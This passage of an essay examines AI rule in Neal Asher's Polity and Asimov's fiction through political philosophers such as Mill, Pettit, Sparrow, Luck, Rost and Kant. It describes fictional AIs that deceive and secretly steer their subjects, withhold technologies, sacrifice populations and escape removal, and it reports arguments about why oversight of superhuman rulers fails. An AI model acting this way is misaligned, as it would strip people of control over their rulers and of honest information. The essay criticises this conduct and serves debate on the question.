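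But a doctor normally asks the patient first and uses a weakened germ, whereas Erebus carried the real disease. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trillion people live in the Polity and that Erebus had only a 1 per cent chance of wiping them all out. The expected loss would be ten billion lives, which may be more than the war killed. TV Tropes praises the Polity's AIs for regarding Jain technology as a weapon for sterilising the galaxy. An AI that took this view should have destroyed the nodes or warned everybody about them.

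Earth Central also overlooked its own part in the stagnation. The AIs make the Polity's important decisions, so people have had little reason to practise making them. Earth Central could have stepped back, as some of Asimov's robots did, by letting planets elect their own governments or by putting humans in charge of some of the fleet. It would have lost some power, but probably very few people would have died. It could also have reversed these changes if they failed, while most of the deaths were permanent.

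Giskard did comparable harm when he let Earth become radioactive, but he found someone else's plot nearly complete and had only moments to decide. Earth Central had years to change its mind or ask for advice.

Goodreads reviewers found more to think about in this novel than in the earlier books. One writes that it tests the idea of the greatest good for the greatest number when that might mean sacrificing a couple of solar systems. The people in those systems can't argue against the sacrifice because they don't know it is being considered.

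### Can Cormac hold the AIs to account?

One LibraryThing reader enjoys the idea of Cormac as the AIs' bogeyman because somebody needs to keep Earth Central honest. Earth Central is punished for what it did, unlike Asimov's guardians. The Machines never answer to Vrasayana for his factory, and Daneel is still in charge after twenty thousand years. Cormac's success shows that the most powerful mind in the Polity can misjudge a single human being.

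However, he succeeds only because he has several unlikely advantages. He is a senior agent, so he can visit the battlefields and question witnesses. He has known some of the people and AIs involved for years. He can also travel through underspace without a ship or a runcible, which must make him very hard to keep out. A farmer on Klurhammon who suspected the same thing would have had no way to investigate it, and no court or parliament to tell.

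Even the other AIs, which vote only when Earth Central allows it, seem to have had no regular procedure for removing their leader. TV Tropes describes an operation that served as a trap for disloyal AIs, in which several young warships stole a restricted weapon and gave themselves away. Earth Central's subordinates had no similar way to test Earth Central.

Cormac acts as detective, judge and executioner. He may well have judged correctly, but nobody else examined his evidence before he acted. The public did not choose the submind that replaced Earth Central, and it appears to have the same powers. Roman emperors faced a similar check from their own bodyguards, who murdered several of them. The murders made emperors careful to pay the guards, but ordinary Romans still had no say in who ruled them.

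The threat of another visit from Cormac may restrain the new Earth Central, depending on what the AI wants. A selfish ruler has good reason to fear death, but one that would sacrifice billions of people to save humanity from decline might sacrifice itself for the same purpose. Asher says his AIs lack the ambition of human politicians, which makes them harder to bribe but may also make them harder to frighten. The new ruler could also conclude that the old one's main mistake was letting Cormac find out what it had done.

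Nobody can vote Cormac out either. He has promised no one that he will use his ability only against guilty AIs. If he becomes corrupt, tired or mistaken, citizens will have a second power above them that they can't control. They would be safer if an elected body could open Earth Central's records and dismiss it, even if that body was slower than Cormac and sometimes wrong.

### Penny Royal

Earth Central at least had a reason it could present as benevolent. Penny Royal, the AI at the centre of *Dark Intelligence* (2015), *War Factory* (2016) and *Infinity Engine* (2017), shows how badly an AI can go wrong and how long it can remain free.

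During the prador war, Penny Royal controlled a Polity destroyer. Thorvald Spear, a soldier trapped on a planet surrounded by the enemy, saw the ship coming and thought it would rescue him, but it slaughtered the Polity's own forces. Doctors bring Spear back to life more than a hundred years later, and he discovers that Penny Royal is still at large. It has been granting people's wishes. When the gangster Isobel Satomi asked it for power, it started turning her into a giant carnivorous centipede.

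Spear sets out for revenge on Penny Royal, an AI that he believes simply turned on its own side. But in his introduction to the novels, Asher writes that Penny Royal went mad because of "orders no soldier should be forced to obey". Whoever gave those orders shares the blame. In the Polity, that was probably another AI, and because it was sane, a search for one mad machine would miss it.

The Polity's response to Penny Royal doesn't look much like justice. In *The Technician* (2010), set before the trilogy, Penny Royal tries to load an ancient alien mind into an animal's body, and a device left by the aliens nearly destroys the AI. SelfAwarePatterns explains that Amistad, an old war drone interested in insane minds, then finds Penny Royal, removes the part that was making it mad, and takes it on as an assistant. Amistad may have been right to treat it as a patient, since a soldier broken by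 his orders deserves some sympathy. But Penny Royal's victims get no hearing, and two of them, Spear and Satomi, hunt it themselves.

Penny Royal eventually rights many of its wrongs and leaves the universe through a black hole. It decides for itself how to make amends, so its victims are as dependent on it as they were when it was mad.

The AIs that do police the Polity aren't always reassuring. In SFFWorld's *Neal Asher Interview* (2015), Asher lists the Brockle, a swarm of robots that works as a Polity interrogator, among the trilogy's "nasty and seriously odd characters". He also recalls a joke from one of the Cormac books in which a man reminds a robot that it must not harm humans or let them come to harm, and it replies, "Whatever gave you that strange idea?" Susan Calvin trusted the Machines because she knew the Laws were built into them, but Polity citizens have no such guarantee.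 They must judge each AI by its behaviour, which they may not be able to see.

### Technologies that the AIs keep secret

Penny Royal uses inventions that don't appear in novels set later. Asher told SFFWorld that the AIs forbid the technology and keep it secret because they don't want to deal with the consequences yet. He cheerfully calls this explanation waffle to cover a gap between books written out of order. Still, it means the AIs decide which discoveries others may know about, and for how long.

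The Polity has good reasons to restrict some machines. One such machine stops ships from entering underspace by bouncing a black hole back and forth through a runcible, and according to TV Tropes, a fault in it could destroy a star. Human governments also keep nuclear weapon designs secret, and few people think everyone should have them.

But a government can hide how to build a bomb while admitting that it has one. Citizens can then argue about whether to keep it, who should control it and when to use it. If the AIs hide a technology's existence, nobody else can ask whether the AIs are using it, or whether it might cure a disease. Earth Central's dealings with Erebus give people a particular reason to ask, because those dealings also involved a technology that everyone else was supposed to leave alone.

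### Watching the AIs, from 2018 to 2026

The trilogy that begins with *The Soldier* (2018) is set after Cormac's overthrow of the old Earth Central, and its AIs handle Jain technology with more care. *Russell Letson Reviews The Human by Neal Asher* explains that a vast quantity of it has turned up around a strange star. Orlandine, once a fugitive, must now keep it in and keep would-be users out. Polity and prador fleets watch the same region because neither side can let the other have the technology. The rivalry is dangerous, but it puts a check on the new Earth Central that the old one lacked, because the prador are strong enough to object if it tries to use the technology. Earth Central arrives in person in the last book, *The Human* (2020), when the Jain technology breaks out.

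*War Bodies* (2023) is set late in the prador war, before Cormac's career. Its hero, Piper, belongs to the Cyberat, whose army the Polity wants. His father has secretly built experimental machinery into Piper's bones. With the Polity's help, Piper becomes a brilliant general who can completely control his troops' behaviour and loyalty.

The Hierarch of Masada had a similar power over his soldiers, and it was part of what made him a tyrant, yet the Polity encourages it in an ally. The novel does acknowledge the problem, and Letson finds that it gives as much attention to Piper's conscience as to his battles. Piper and the AIs guiding him have to weigh the lives and independence of the people he leads against benefits that may be distant and uncertain.

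Letson compares the Polity with the Culture, the AI-run civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, and finds Asher's universe bleaker. Its dangers excuse some of the AIs' ruthlessness towards the prador, who eat people, but not the war with Erebus, because Earth Central had helped to create that danger.

Cormac returns in *Dark Diamond* (2025), the first book of the Time's Shadow trilogy, where he now regularly polices the AIs. Penny Royal has left a black diamond to a ship's captain named Blite. Whenever somebody kills Blite, the diamond turns back time by a few minutes so he can try to survive. According to Pan Macmillan's *Dark Diamond* page, a ruthless AI named Straeger wants this power. SelfAwarePatterns' *Dark Diamond* (2025) explains that Cormac assembles a team to help Blite and make sure the Polity's AIs don't abuse the situation.

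According to the same review, the AIs supposedly serve humanity's best interests, though people don't always agree with them and individuals may suffer. So the novel still treats AI rule as something that needs watching. It also shows that the watching is unreliable, because the diamond somehow makes the AIs incurious about it, and for a while they don't notice what they ought to be investigating. Then one of Cormac's jumps through space goes wrong, and he has to fight for his life in an unknown place.

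In the sequel, *Dark Agent*, published in May 2026, Straeger is trying to use an army of mutated prador to start a devastating war. Pan Macmillan's page for the novel presents the Polity's ruling AI as one of the defenders this time, in an uneasy alliance with the prador kingdom. The alliance could affect every citizen of the Polity for centuries. While the rulers arrange it, Cormac is trapped with Blite on a war-torn planet, looking for a way to repair a ship.

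## Whether a kind ruler who cannot be removed leaves people free

Even if the new Earth Central has learned from the fall of the old one and never again sacrifices the people it governs, they still can't dismiss it. Philosophers have long argued about this kind of ruler, usually using a good king as their example.

### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill calls it a pernicious misconception that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed, which was a common saying in Britain. He first points out that the saying assumes a despot who knows in detail how every branch of government is working in every district, and who can find time for all of it in a twenty-four-hour day. A king could not do this, but an AI might. Asimov's Machines receive data from every industry on Earth,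 and Asher's Earth Central has lesser AIs running its planets.

But Mill objects to the despot even if he succeeds. The result, he says, would be one superhuman mind "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". Few people will take the trouble to think about a question when their answer can have no effect. Scientists would carry on with science, and officials would still learn to administer, but most people would know public affairs only as they might know a craft whose tools they had never used. They would also care less about their country, because they would have nothing to do for it. Asimov's Earth has gone further, since even its officials, Ching and Madame Szegeczowska, have very little to do.

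Mill also considers a milder despot, who keeps his power in reserve and allows a free press, local self-government and perhaps an elected council. Mill thinks this arrangement can't last, because sooner or later most people will oppose something the despot wants. If the despot gives way, he becomes a constitutional king. If he doesn't, he must either crush the opposition or face a permanent quarrel, which he will eventually lose. The claim that he will lose assumes he is one man who needs other people to fight for him. Earth Central has warships that take no orders from humans, so it could refuse to give way for centuries.

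Mill concludes that a good despotism is worse than a bad one in any country "at all advanced in civilisation", because it saps people's energy. He argues that two generations of mild rule under Augustus left the Romans too weak to rebel against Tiberius. He makes an exception for a temporary dictator who uses his power to remove obstacles to freedom. Daneel might claim this exception, since he thinks humanity isn't ready to look after itself, but his rule lasts twenty thousand years, which is long for a temporary dictatorship. Mill also says that a despot who really educates his people will make them want to control their own affairs. One could therefore test a guardian's sincerity by asking whether the people in his care are getting closer to replacing him.

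Most of Mill's argument concerns what despotism does to people's characters, and it rests on a few examples from history. Plenty of voters in elected democracies are passive too. A despot who noticed that his people were becoming passive might also try to cure them, as Giskard did by encouraging emigration and the old Earth Central did, monstrously, with a war. If some gentler cure worked, much of Mill's case would fail. He could still object that however much liberty people had, they would hold it "on sufferance", because the despot could take it back at any moment.

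### Tocqueville's guardians

The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described a related danger in *Democracy in America* in 1840, but he expected it to grow up inside democracies. He says the Roman emperors had unlimited power but couldn't reach into most people's daily lives, so their tyranny was violent but narrow. He thought a modern state could be mild and reach everyone, and that it would "degrade men without tormenting them". He imagines a vast protective power that looks after people's pleasures, directs their industry and divides up their inheritances. Unlike a parent, who prepares a child to be an adult, this power keeps people in childhood for ever. Like Williamson's humanoids, which fit the description almost perfectly, it seldom forces people to act but constantly stops them from acting.

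Tocqueville thought elections would help less than people hoped. Voters would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then return to it, and over time they would become bad at choosing. He still thought an elected ruler far better than one who answered to nobody, partly because people who obey a government they elected can imagine that they are obeying themselves. Norman Muller feels something like this at the end of Asimov's "Franchise", although he hasn't chosen anyone.

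Tocqueville also says he would be inclined to think freedom less necessary in great matters than in small ones, if people could be sure of keeping their small freedoms without having the great ones. He argues that petty interference thwarts people every day until they give up using their own will, whereas commands in important matters are rare and affect only a few. By this measure the Polity is much better than Two Rivers, since its citizens choose their own work, risks and deaths, and the AIs decide only the great matters. But the citizens can't be sure of their small freedoms, because the AIs could withdraw them.

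His remedies include free associations, a free press and courts that anyone can use. He says a large association is like a powerful citizen whom the government can't oppress without protest. The Society for Humanity is such an association, but the Machines weaken it so quietly that its members don't know what to protest about.

### Power that nobody uses

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has turned the complaint about liberty on sufferance into a definition of freedom. His theory is called republican, after a tradition that goes back to the Roman republic, and it defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person or group dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

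1. It has the capacity to interfere with the other.
2. It can interfere on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

The usual example of unfreedom without interference is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that if freedom means only being left alone, the slave becomes freer as he learns to read his master's moods and keep on his good side. Most people would say that he is better off but no freer. Similarly, a colony that wins independence from an empire that mostly ignored it can gain its liberty even if its new government imposes more laws and taxes.

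Power is "arbitrary" here when the people subject to it don't control it, even if it is neither random nor cruel. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes an earlier version of the definition in which Pettit wrote "with impunity and at will" instead. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. When Bob refuses to return it that evening, he interferes with Andrea but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Laws can likewise restrict citizens without dominating them, provided the citizens share control of the government that makes the laws.

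Daneel meets all three conditions because he can adjust the minds of people who have no control over him. Earth Central meets them too, even in years when it harms nobody.

### Why the weather is not a master

By Pettit's definition, people may lose freedom to the Machines even if Calvin is right about every benefit. She claims that humanity loses nothing because it was always at the mercy of forces it didn't understand. But a drought can ruin a farmer without dominating him, because the weather makes no decisions and he has no reason to flatter it. If the Machines run the economy well, he will be richer and safer, but he will also have a master for the first time.

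She could reply that the Machines aren't masters either. As Hamilton reports, the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that an algorithm has no will and so can't dominate anyone, although the people who control it might use it that way. This would be true of a Machine that only worked out how much steel to make. But on Calvin's own theory, the Machines protect themselves, conceal what they are doing and remove people who stand in their way, which is close enough to having a will.

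Calvin would do better to reply that the economy, unlike the weather, depends on people's decisions. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) argues that other people's decisions can upset almost anybody's life in a market, and that political choices shape how badly. It treats this as a reason to doubt Pettit's definition, because if the mere possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, most of the world's population already live like slaves. Calvin could use this to argue that the Machines have freed people from many masters. A steelworker used to depend on the factory's owner, the owner's competitors and the finance minister, and now none of them matters much. But he could leave one owner for another or help vote the minister out, and he can't leave the Machines or vote them out.

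### The pets of a kind owner

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's theory to explain what would be wrong with that. Many researchers hope to make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, care about human welfare. Sparrow thinks this would not solve the main problem, because the AI would still be a dictator even if it interfered only for people's good.

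Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then merely carries it out. This would be better, but he says that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to reasons, and people must be able to stop it when its own reasons don't convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Those who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any such attempt, which is why they are so anxious for it to be friendly. People would therefore depend on its goodwill and have good reason to pander to it, as cats and dogs do with whoever feeds them. Pettit's "eyeball test" for freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and Sparrow doesn't think anyone could pass it with a superintelligence.

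Asimov and Asher are more hopeful about overthrowing machines, but Bakst and Cormac each act alone, so their victories don't give the public any control.

Sparrow then argues that even if an AI were certain never to want to harm people, they would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, or that a machine with one would count as a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also fix its idea of people's interests, which might differ from their own.

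The First Law seems to be the limit he describes until the robots put humanity above individuals. Williamson's story shows the opposite danger, in which the humanoids never reinterpret their Prime Directive and people are trapped because it can't change.

Even if nobody reinterpreted the First Law, it would not make people free in Pettit's sense. It stops robots from doing what they consider harmful, but for Pettit, freedom depends on whether people control what the robots do. The Second Law comes much closer to giving people that control because it makes robots obey them. Bob, with his key, behaves like a robot following an order Andrea gave in advance. But the First Law outranks the Second, and in these stories the robots decide what counts as harm, so they also decide which orders to obey.

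Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. He allows that there might be circumstances in which they should agree to become an AI's pets. Byerley's world could be in such circumstances, because it might not survive another war.

### Would God be a tyrant?

The philosopher Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's reasoning roughly like this:

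1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck then puts God in place of the superintelligence and finds that every step of the argument still works. God's goodness gives people no control over him. They couldn't overthrow him or look him in the eye as equals. If Sparrow is right, people should also hope there is no God, even a perfectly good one who has never intervened in the world. Anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, must therefore reject one of the premises.

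Luck suggests rejecting the first, and compares two imaginary futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity become rich, and people grow decadent and fearful and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other intelligent life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, although the AI in it dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want to be optimally free rather than completely free, meaning that they should have as much freedom as they can under a ruler that would interfere only when that was right.

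Luck uses parents as an example to show that domination is sometimes acceptable. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that nobody could bring up children properly without some unchecked power over them, but that parents should have as little of it as possible. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laws on children's rights were an improvement because they reduced parents' arbitrary power, even though no law could remove all of it without destroying family life. Children also grow up, and a good parent expects them to. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children.

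The story of the two futures works partly because Luck tells the reader that the AI is right. In the *Foundation* novels of the 1990s, robots get rid of the Galaxy's other intelligent life, for humanity's sake, before the human settlers arrive. An AI strong enough to prevent such a crime could also commit it, and the people it governs couldn't stop it.

Luck's God also differs from a machine in being good by definition, since defining a machine as good wouldn't make it good. People can also decide whether to build a superintelligence, but not whether God exists. Luck accepts that the real question is whether a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and isn't confident that it would.

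### Checks that fail together

People would also need some way of finding out what kind of ruler they had. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Tony Rost, 2026) examines how they do this now, when they hand power to experts who know more than they do. Politicians deliberately leave a central bank alone to set interest rates, for example, but the bank publishes minutes of its meetings, its officials have to justify themselves to the legislature, and politicians choose who runs it. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. For example, a bank whose reasoning is obscure must still answer questions, and its governor can still lose the job.

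These checks all work because legislators, with some help from economists, can judge the bank for themselves, for instance by seeing whether inflation is on target. Rost argues that if a ruler's abilities were far enough above everyone else's, the checks would all fail at once. Legislators could read the ruler's reasons but not follow them, so they couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one or know when to dismiss the ruler. It might also be able to evade any penalty. Better tools may help people follow reasoning that is merely hidden or tangled, but they won't help if the reasoning is beyond any human mind even when fully disclosed.

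Byerley runs into all three failures in "The Evitable Conflict". He can't have the Machines inspected or get an explanation from them, and if Calvin is right, he can't stop them either. He can still see the surplus steel and the rising waste, but he can't tell from them whether the Machines are breaking down or carrying out a plan.

Rost considers a superintelligence whose constitution gives it only a limited job, and which honestly tries to do that job. It still fails four of Rost's six tests. Everything depends on a single system, and its job keeps growing, though better institutions might solve these two problems. The job grows when legislatures hand it more work because it has done well, when it exceeds its powers in an emergency and people approve afterwards, or when nobody can say where its job ends. (The Polity acquired Elysium in an emergency.) Citizens also can't follow its reasons,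 and it dominates them. Rost thinks these two problems need new political theory, because the existing theories all assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds.

The tests come from democratic theory, but they aren't biased against experts in general. Rost argues that they give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks do fairly well on accountability. However, Rost defines a "radical" gap in ability as one wide enough to break the checks that work on human institutions, so it is partly true by definition that the checks break. That leaves open how wide the gap would be for a particular ruler doing a particular job. For example, people can judge a Machine's advice on steel by counting the steel, but they have no such way to judge its choice of what kind of civilisation people should have.

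Rost suggests limiting AI rulers to work whose results people can judge, and having several AIs check one another. Asimov's Earth has four Machines, but each relies on the others' figures and, if Calvin is right, all four are keeping the same secret.

### Does only the risk matter?

Some philosophers, going back at least to William Paley in 1785, deny that unused power makes people unfree. They hold that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a person whose master will almost certainly leave him alone is almost as free as a person with no master.

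The risk has two parts:

chance of interference = chance that the ruler wants to interfere × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Suppose a kind AI faces no checks and has a 1 per cent chance of wanting to interfere. It would certainly succeed, so the risk of interference is 1 per cent. Suppose also that an ambitious politician has a 50 per cent chance of wanting to interfere, but courts and voters leave only a 2 per cent chance of success. The risk is again 1 per cent. If freedom depends only on the risk of interference, people are equally free under both.

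According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit replies that one can reduce the risk by making the master a better person or by making him less of a master, but only the latter makes people freer. In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), Frank Lovett and Pettit add that they do care about probability. They want interference to be as unlikely as possible *whatever the ruler wants*, so they are concerned with the second number in the formula.

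Their critics can fairly ask why the second number should count for more when the total is the same. One reason is that people can reduce the second number by passing laws and learn from experience how well those laws work, while the first is hidden in the ruler's mind. A ruler that lives for thousands of years also has more time to change. If Daneel had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong in any given year, the chance that he would do so at least once in 20,000 years would be about 86 per cent.

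This defence of Pettit depends on risk, so it would fail if a ruler's kindness were certain. Pettit's only remaining complaint would be about people's standing, since they would live as they like by somebody else's permission. People would differ widely in how much they minded that.

Even people who mind having a ruler they cannot remove may want other things more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community where fixed, public rules regulate life in the smallest detail. Nobody there has arbitrary power over anyone else, but people have little choice about anything. Most people would probably rather live in the Polity than in such a community.

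### Could a crowd dominate too?

The philosopher Thomas Simpson raised a different difficulty in 2017, which Lovett and Pettit restate and then answer. Republicans say that the people must be able to bring down a government that turns against them, and the people have this power only because they could act together if they had to. But a crowd that could bring down a government could also attack any one person, and so could the customers in a café. If unused power is enough for domination, then everyone is at the mercy of some group, and nobody can be free.

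Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might form a group can't yet act as one. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, but each would have to know that the other wanted to, and they would have to plan where to meet. In a decent society, it is risky to go round asking. By contrast, each white customer of a café in the early twentieth-century American South knew that the rest would help to throw out a black customer, so they dominated him even if nobody touched him.

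In a healthy democracy, citizens know that others will support them against a government that breaks the constitution, and they have organisations ready to resist it. They have no similar understanding that others would help them attack a neighbour, and anyone who suggested it would probably meet with disgust.

This works well for the jogger but less well for another example, a slave with three masters, any two of whom could control him by acting together. Lovett and Pettit say that if the masters haven't yet arranged to do so, they don't dominate him, although he may have good reason to fear them because they could arrange it so easily. The difference between being dominated and being very likely to be dominated soon is rather small, and the critics who care only about risk could fairly count this case in their favor.

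Unlike the jogger's neighbours, AIs have no trouble finding one another. The humanoids share a single mind, and the Machines share their data. People who might resist them do have that trouble, and the Machines make it worse by removing the Society's members from powerful posts. Lovett and Pettit also warn that citizens may not support a protest if bread and circuses have made them indifferent to politics. In Asher's Quiet War, comfort made the public similarly indifferent.

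## Whether secrecy or consent changes the answer

By Pettit's definition, Daneel and Earth Central both dominate the people they rule, because those people can't control or remove them. But Daneel also hides from his subjects, which seems to give them a further complaint, and a planet that voted to join the Polity seems to have less to complain about than one he secretly steers. Whether these differences matter depends on what is wrong with secrecy and what such a vote can achieve.

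### Kant's publicity test

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. For example, if a state announced that it would break its promises to allies whenever its survival seemed to require it, nobody would ally with it. Kant thought that a plan bound to arouse everyone's opposition must do so because it threatens everyone with injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this test hypothetical publicity, since it concerns only what would happen if the principle were announced.

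The test allows some secrets, because it applies to principles rather than every detail. The police can announce that they use unmarked cars without publishing the number plates. Abolitionists in the northern United States said openly that they helped people escape from slavery, and hid only the routes and the names.

The Machines' silence is hard to defend because they could not explain it openly without defeating its purpose. Telling people that they were shaping mankind's future, and hiding this to spare its pride, would hurt that pride. By Calvin's own account, people would also resist if they knew the Machines were leading them towards a way of life they would dislike at first sight.

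People might accept a gentler principle, that the Machines withhold any answer likely to do more harm than good. If the Machines asked, some people would agree to this, just as some patients ask a doctor not to tell them how long they have left. But those patients know they are ill and can change their minds, whereas the Machines never ask anyone.

Calvin may also have guessed wrong about what people would prefer. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 76 per cent of 5,154 American adults said that employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and fewer than 6 per cent disagreed. If people want to know when AI evaluates a job application, a ruler should hesitate to call it kind to conceal AI control over the future of civilisation.

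Some of the secrecy in the *Foundation* novels is easier to defend. Seldon hides his forecasts from the people of Terminus but not the fact that he made them, while Daneel hides everything. Daneel's principle is roughly that a robot may adjust the minds of powerful people when it judges that humanity will benefit, and an emperor who heard it would be unlikely to keep him as First Minister. Psychohistory requires the public to be ignorant of its forecasts, which might justify hiding a forecast but is a much weaker reason to hide who is acting on it.

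Kant warned that passing the publicity test doesn't make a principle just, since a ruler with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide its plans. Earth Central could announce without consequence that it will never allow an election for its own post. Kant also used the test to conclude that rebellion is wrong even against a tyrant, because rebels must plot in secret while a sovereign can openly announce the penalty for rebellion. By this reasoning, Bakst acted unjustly when he deceived Multivac, which was open about what it punished.

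Many readers will find that perverse. Weak people often need secrecy to protect themselves from strong ones, so the test is more convincing for rulers than for people trying to escape them. Daneel is not weak in the way a fugitive is, because he can make enemies forget why they were angry. He might still claim to be weak, since a frightened Galaxy could destroy its few robots.

### Sidgwick and Government House

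The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) thought that secrecy could sometimes make an act right. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produce. In a passage from *The Methods of Ethics*, reprinted in *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he considers exceptions to useful rules such as telling the truth. An exception may do good in itself but set a bad example, so that less careful people copy it and weaken the rule. If nobody finds out, there is no bad example, and the good remains. Sidgwick adds that people who hold this opinion should keep it fairly secret too.

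To illustrate Sidgwick's argument with invented figures, suppose that a lie does 10 units of good, but that its discovery would do 50 units of damage to people's trust. The lie is worth telling if the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of 50 is 10. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the lie is worth telling even if discovery would do almost 1,000 units of damage. The argument therefore permits more secrecy to a ruler that is better at hiding. Giskard and Daneel can erase the memory of anyone who finds them out, so it would let them keep almost any secret that did some good.

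De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), arguing that his conclusion seems to follow from judging acts by their results. In Singer's mild example, people who hear that morality demands large sacrifices for strangers may lose respect for morality altogether, so asking for less than one really thinks right could help the poor more. But anyone can read Singer's books and decide to give more, whereas Daneel's subjects cannot look up what he thinks.

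Another English philosopher, Bernard Williams, called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a colonial governor. In this arrangement, an enlightened few know the real reasons for what happens and manage everyone else, who live by simpler beliefs that the few find useful. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams also objected that the same split can occur within a single person, who must sincerely feel that lying is wrong while calculating when to lie.

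Secrecy made it easier for colonial governors to govern badly, because an official who never explains himself to the people he governs doesn't hear what he has missed. Sidgwick's defenders can say that the governors did wrong because they governed badly, not because they kept secrets. But even a utilitarian should worry that secrecy leads to mistakes, since Sidgwick's argument works only if the person keeping the secret has calculated correctly. Giskard had to guess whether eight billion people would leave Earth in time, and he couldn't ask any of them without giving the secret away.

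The philosopher Brad Hooker judges moral rules by their consequences, but rejects rules that people could not acknowledge publicly. *Publicity in morality* (2010) explains that moral rules must be suitable for teaching to others and for justifying one's behaviour to them. The Machines could not justify the loss of the iodine plant to Vrasayana without telling him what they were doing.

### Governing a town under a hidden ruler

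Asimov's hidden rulers leave many decisions to local people. Trantor's districts, for example, keep their own ways of life. Rost mentions the view that local self-government is valuable for its own sake, because communities should settle what mainly affects them even when a higher authority would do it more efficiently. A hidden ruler could respect local self-government better than many open rulers do.

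But local choices depend on beliefs about larger matters. After Giskard lets the radiation rise, an Earth city might hold an open debate and an honest vote, with no robot interfering, and decide to spend fifty years' taxes on a new residential quarter. Its citizens would be building homes for descendants who will have to leave the planet. All voters are ignorant of something, and a city destroyed by an unforeseen earthquake has still governed itself. But these voters lack a fact that Daneel knows and keeps from them to get the result he wants.

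The city can still govern itself on questions where knowing the truth would not have changed its vote. The radiation doesn't matter when the city sets school hours or the date of a festival, but it matters a great deal when the city plans a reservoir. The longer the effects of a decision are meant to last, the more likely it is to depend on something Daneel has hidden, so the people of Earth are left in charge mainly of short-term matters.

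### Consent, acquiescence and satisfaction

Under accepted rule, people know who governs them, but they can accept a ruler in different ways. A patient who agrees to an operation consents to it, while a tenant who pays an unfair rent increase because moving would cost more only acquiesces. People can also be fully satisfied with something they never agreed to.

In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), the philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that one might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, although others carried him aboard asleep and he would have to jump into the sea to leave. The man may be delighted with the food and the captain's sailing, but he still hasn't consented.

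The Quiet War put most people in this man's position. The old governments acquiesced at best, and the public was satisfied. Only the planets that vote on joining the Polity come close to consenting, and even their votes can be defective.

The planets' consent to join the Polity may be invalid because they lacked important information. A patient has not validly consented to an operation if the surgeon concealed that he had caused the injury. Planets that joined before Cormac's discovery could not have known that Earth Central would collude with an enemy that killed millions of Polity citizens, and it isn't clear that later members know either.

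Voters also need a real alternative, though a hard choice can still be valid. A climber injured in an avalanche who accepts rescue consents to it, even if refusing would mean death. The case is different if the rescuers started the avalanche. Masada's slaves are like the first climber, because their own rulers had made their lives unbearable. The people of Elysium are closer to the second case, because they had to accept help from the same government whose agent had brought Skellor to them.

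### How long a vote can bind

Even a free and informed vote leaves open how long it binds people. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considered an extreme case, a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He thought society should usually let adults make their own bad bargains, but that the law should not enforce this one. "It is not freedom," he wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." His reason was that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and by selling himself he gives up all further use of it.

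Mill's argument can't rule out every binding promise, or nobody could enlist in an army. But a soldier's term ends. A Polity citizen is nothing like a slave in private life, so the argument applies only to the political part of the bargain, where it fits rather well. A planet that votes for AI rule, with no later vote, uses its power to choose a government in order to give that power up. In one respect this is worse than the slavery contract Mill rejected. The losers of an ordinary election can hope to win the next one, but here the majority also gives away the power of everyone who voted against joining.

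Later generations are in the same position as the losers. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson calculated that most adults alive at any given time would be dead in about nineteen years, and proposed that every constitution and law should expire after that long so that each generation could choose again. Madison objected that this would unsettle property and weaken the government. In the Polity, where people live for centuries, a vote once a century would meet much of his objection. Most of the original voters would still be alive and would know more about the AIs, and everyone born since would have a first chance to refuse AI rule.

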